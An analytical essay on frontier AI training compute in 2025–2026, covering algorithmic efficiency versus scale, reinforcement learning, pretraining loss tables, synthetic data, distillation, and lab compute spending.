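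机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its own research. He believes this because he thinks algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years. Epoch AI instead attributes about two-thirds of language models' improvement to scale, but its estimate covers a full decade, including years when developers could still multiply compute cheaply.

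Nesov gives a reason to doubt that large runs have become unnecessary. He supposes that Fable 5, released in June 2026, needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods developed since then make training about three times as efficient. Under those assumptions, matching Fable 5 would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, and matching its successors would take more. A developer that combines the better methods with a larger run should also do better than one that uses them only to save compute.

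*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved the start from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its security and the model's alignment. Anthropic evidently still plans to pretrain more powerful models. Nesov guesses that this run will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is probably more than GPT-6 Astra used but below even the lower projection for December 2026. A developer's decision to wait for safety reasons is also a cause of slower growth that had no known role in 2018.

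### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Epoch AI infers that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, a weaker model released that February. OpenAI hasn't published a training compute total for either model.

Epoch AI explains the drop in training compute by arguing that reinforcement learning had become a much better use of additional compute than pretraining. Training models to reason through problems at length improved their results so much that OpenAI could start from a smaller pretrained model and still surpass GPT-4.5. Scaling up the same methods on a model of GPT-4.5's size would have taken more training tasks, experiments and time, while competitors kept releasing models. Epoch AI therefore regarded the drop as temporary.

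Data that the companies published in late 2026 show the same effect in more detail. The table, with figures from 机器之心, compares pretraining loss with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning, so lower is better. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text, so their losses aren't comparable.

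| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4.5 was clearly the best of the four OpenAI models after pretraining, yet o3 scored 12 points higher after OpenAI trained it to reason. Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. The table shows that the size of the pretraining run had become a poor way to rank these models. It doesn't prove that o3 used less compute in total, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of o3's reinforcement learning stage.

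Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its public index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models and reinforcement learning became important. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute show no comparable acceleration.

Published losses can't replace missing compute figures either. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models in November 2026, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a line with one bend to them. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. Larger runs would produce such a change, but so would better data or algorithms, and the loss alone doesn't distinguish between them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of the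 company's position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Companies have the same reason to withhold compute totals.

A small experiment by Patel and Han (2026), reported in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, suggests how much compute better methods can save. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public training recipe and a public text dataset, then trained models on different combinations. With budgets of 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about one forty-fourth of the compute for the same result as in 2019, an improvement of nearly 1.9 times a year. The largest runs use tens of millions of times more compute, so the figure may not apply to them. The experiment also leaves out reinforcement learning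 and whatever companies keep secret.

### What a count of the final run leaves out

Training compute was easiest to define when a developer trained a model once, on text that people had written. Reinforcement learning makes compute harder to calculate, but outsiders can still estimate it if they know how many tokens the model generated during training, which developers rarely disclose. At about 10 FLOP per parameter per generated token, reinforcement learning with 10 trillion generated tokens uses as much compute as pretraining the same model on almost 17 trillion tokens.

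Synthetic data, which is text that another model writes for use in training, raises a harder problem: whether to count the compute used to write it. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the rule of six. If a model with a trillion active parameters wrote 5 trillion of those tokens, writing them took another 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly doubling the total. A count of the smaller model's own training run leaves this out. The same ambiguity probably explains Epoch AI's two very different figures for AlphaGo Zero.

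Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger one's outputs, makes the omission larger. If the trillion-parameter model in the example was trained on 30 trillion tokens, its training took 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 15 times as much as the smaller model's. Without it, the smaller model would have needed more compute to reach the same level. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that running models at a given level of ability has become cheaper mostly because frontier models are distilled into small ones. Nesov suspects that Anthropic used Mythos in this way to improve one of its Opus models. A model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP may therefore depend on an earlier run that used well over that amount.

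Several releases can also share one pretraining run. The three Sonnet models in the table have the same loss, which suggests they started from the same pretrained model or very similar ones. Each model's total includes the earlier stages, so adding the three totals would count a shared run three times. Nesov thinks both companies now resume pretraining on existing models between releases, so it isn't always clear where one run ends and the next begins.

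Experiments are the largest omission. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need large amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measures that the company wants to share with the public. Such figures could eventually show whether experiments are taking a growing share of compute, which final-run totals and overall spending cannot show.

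Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 35 percent utilization, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $160 million. If 60 percent of Anthropic's spending went to training and research, as in 2025, it could have paid for about 37 runs of that size.
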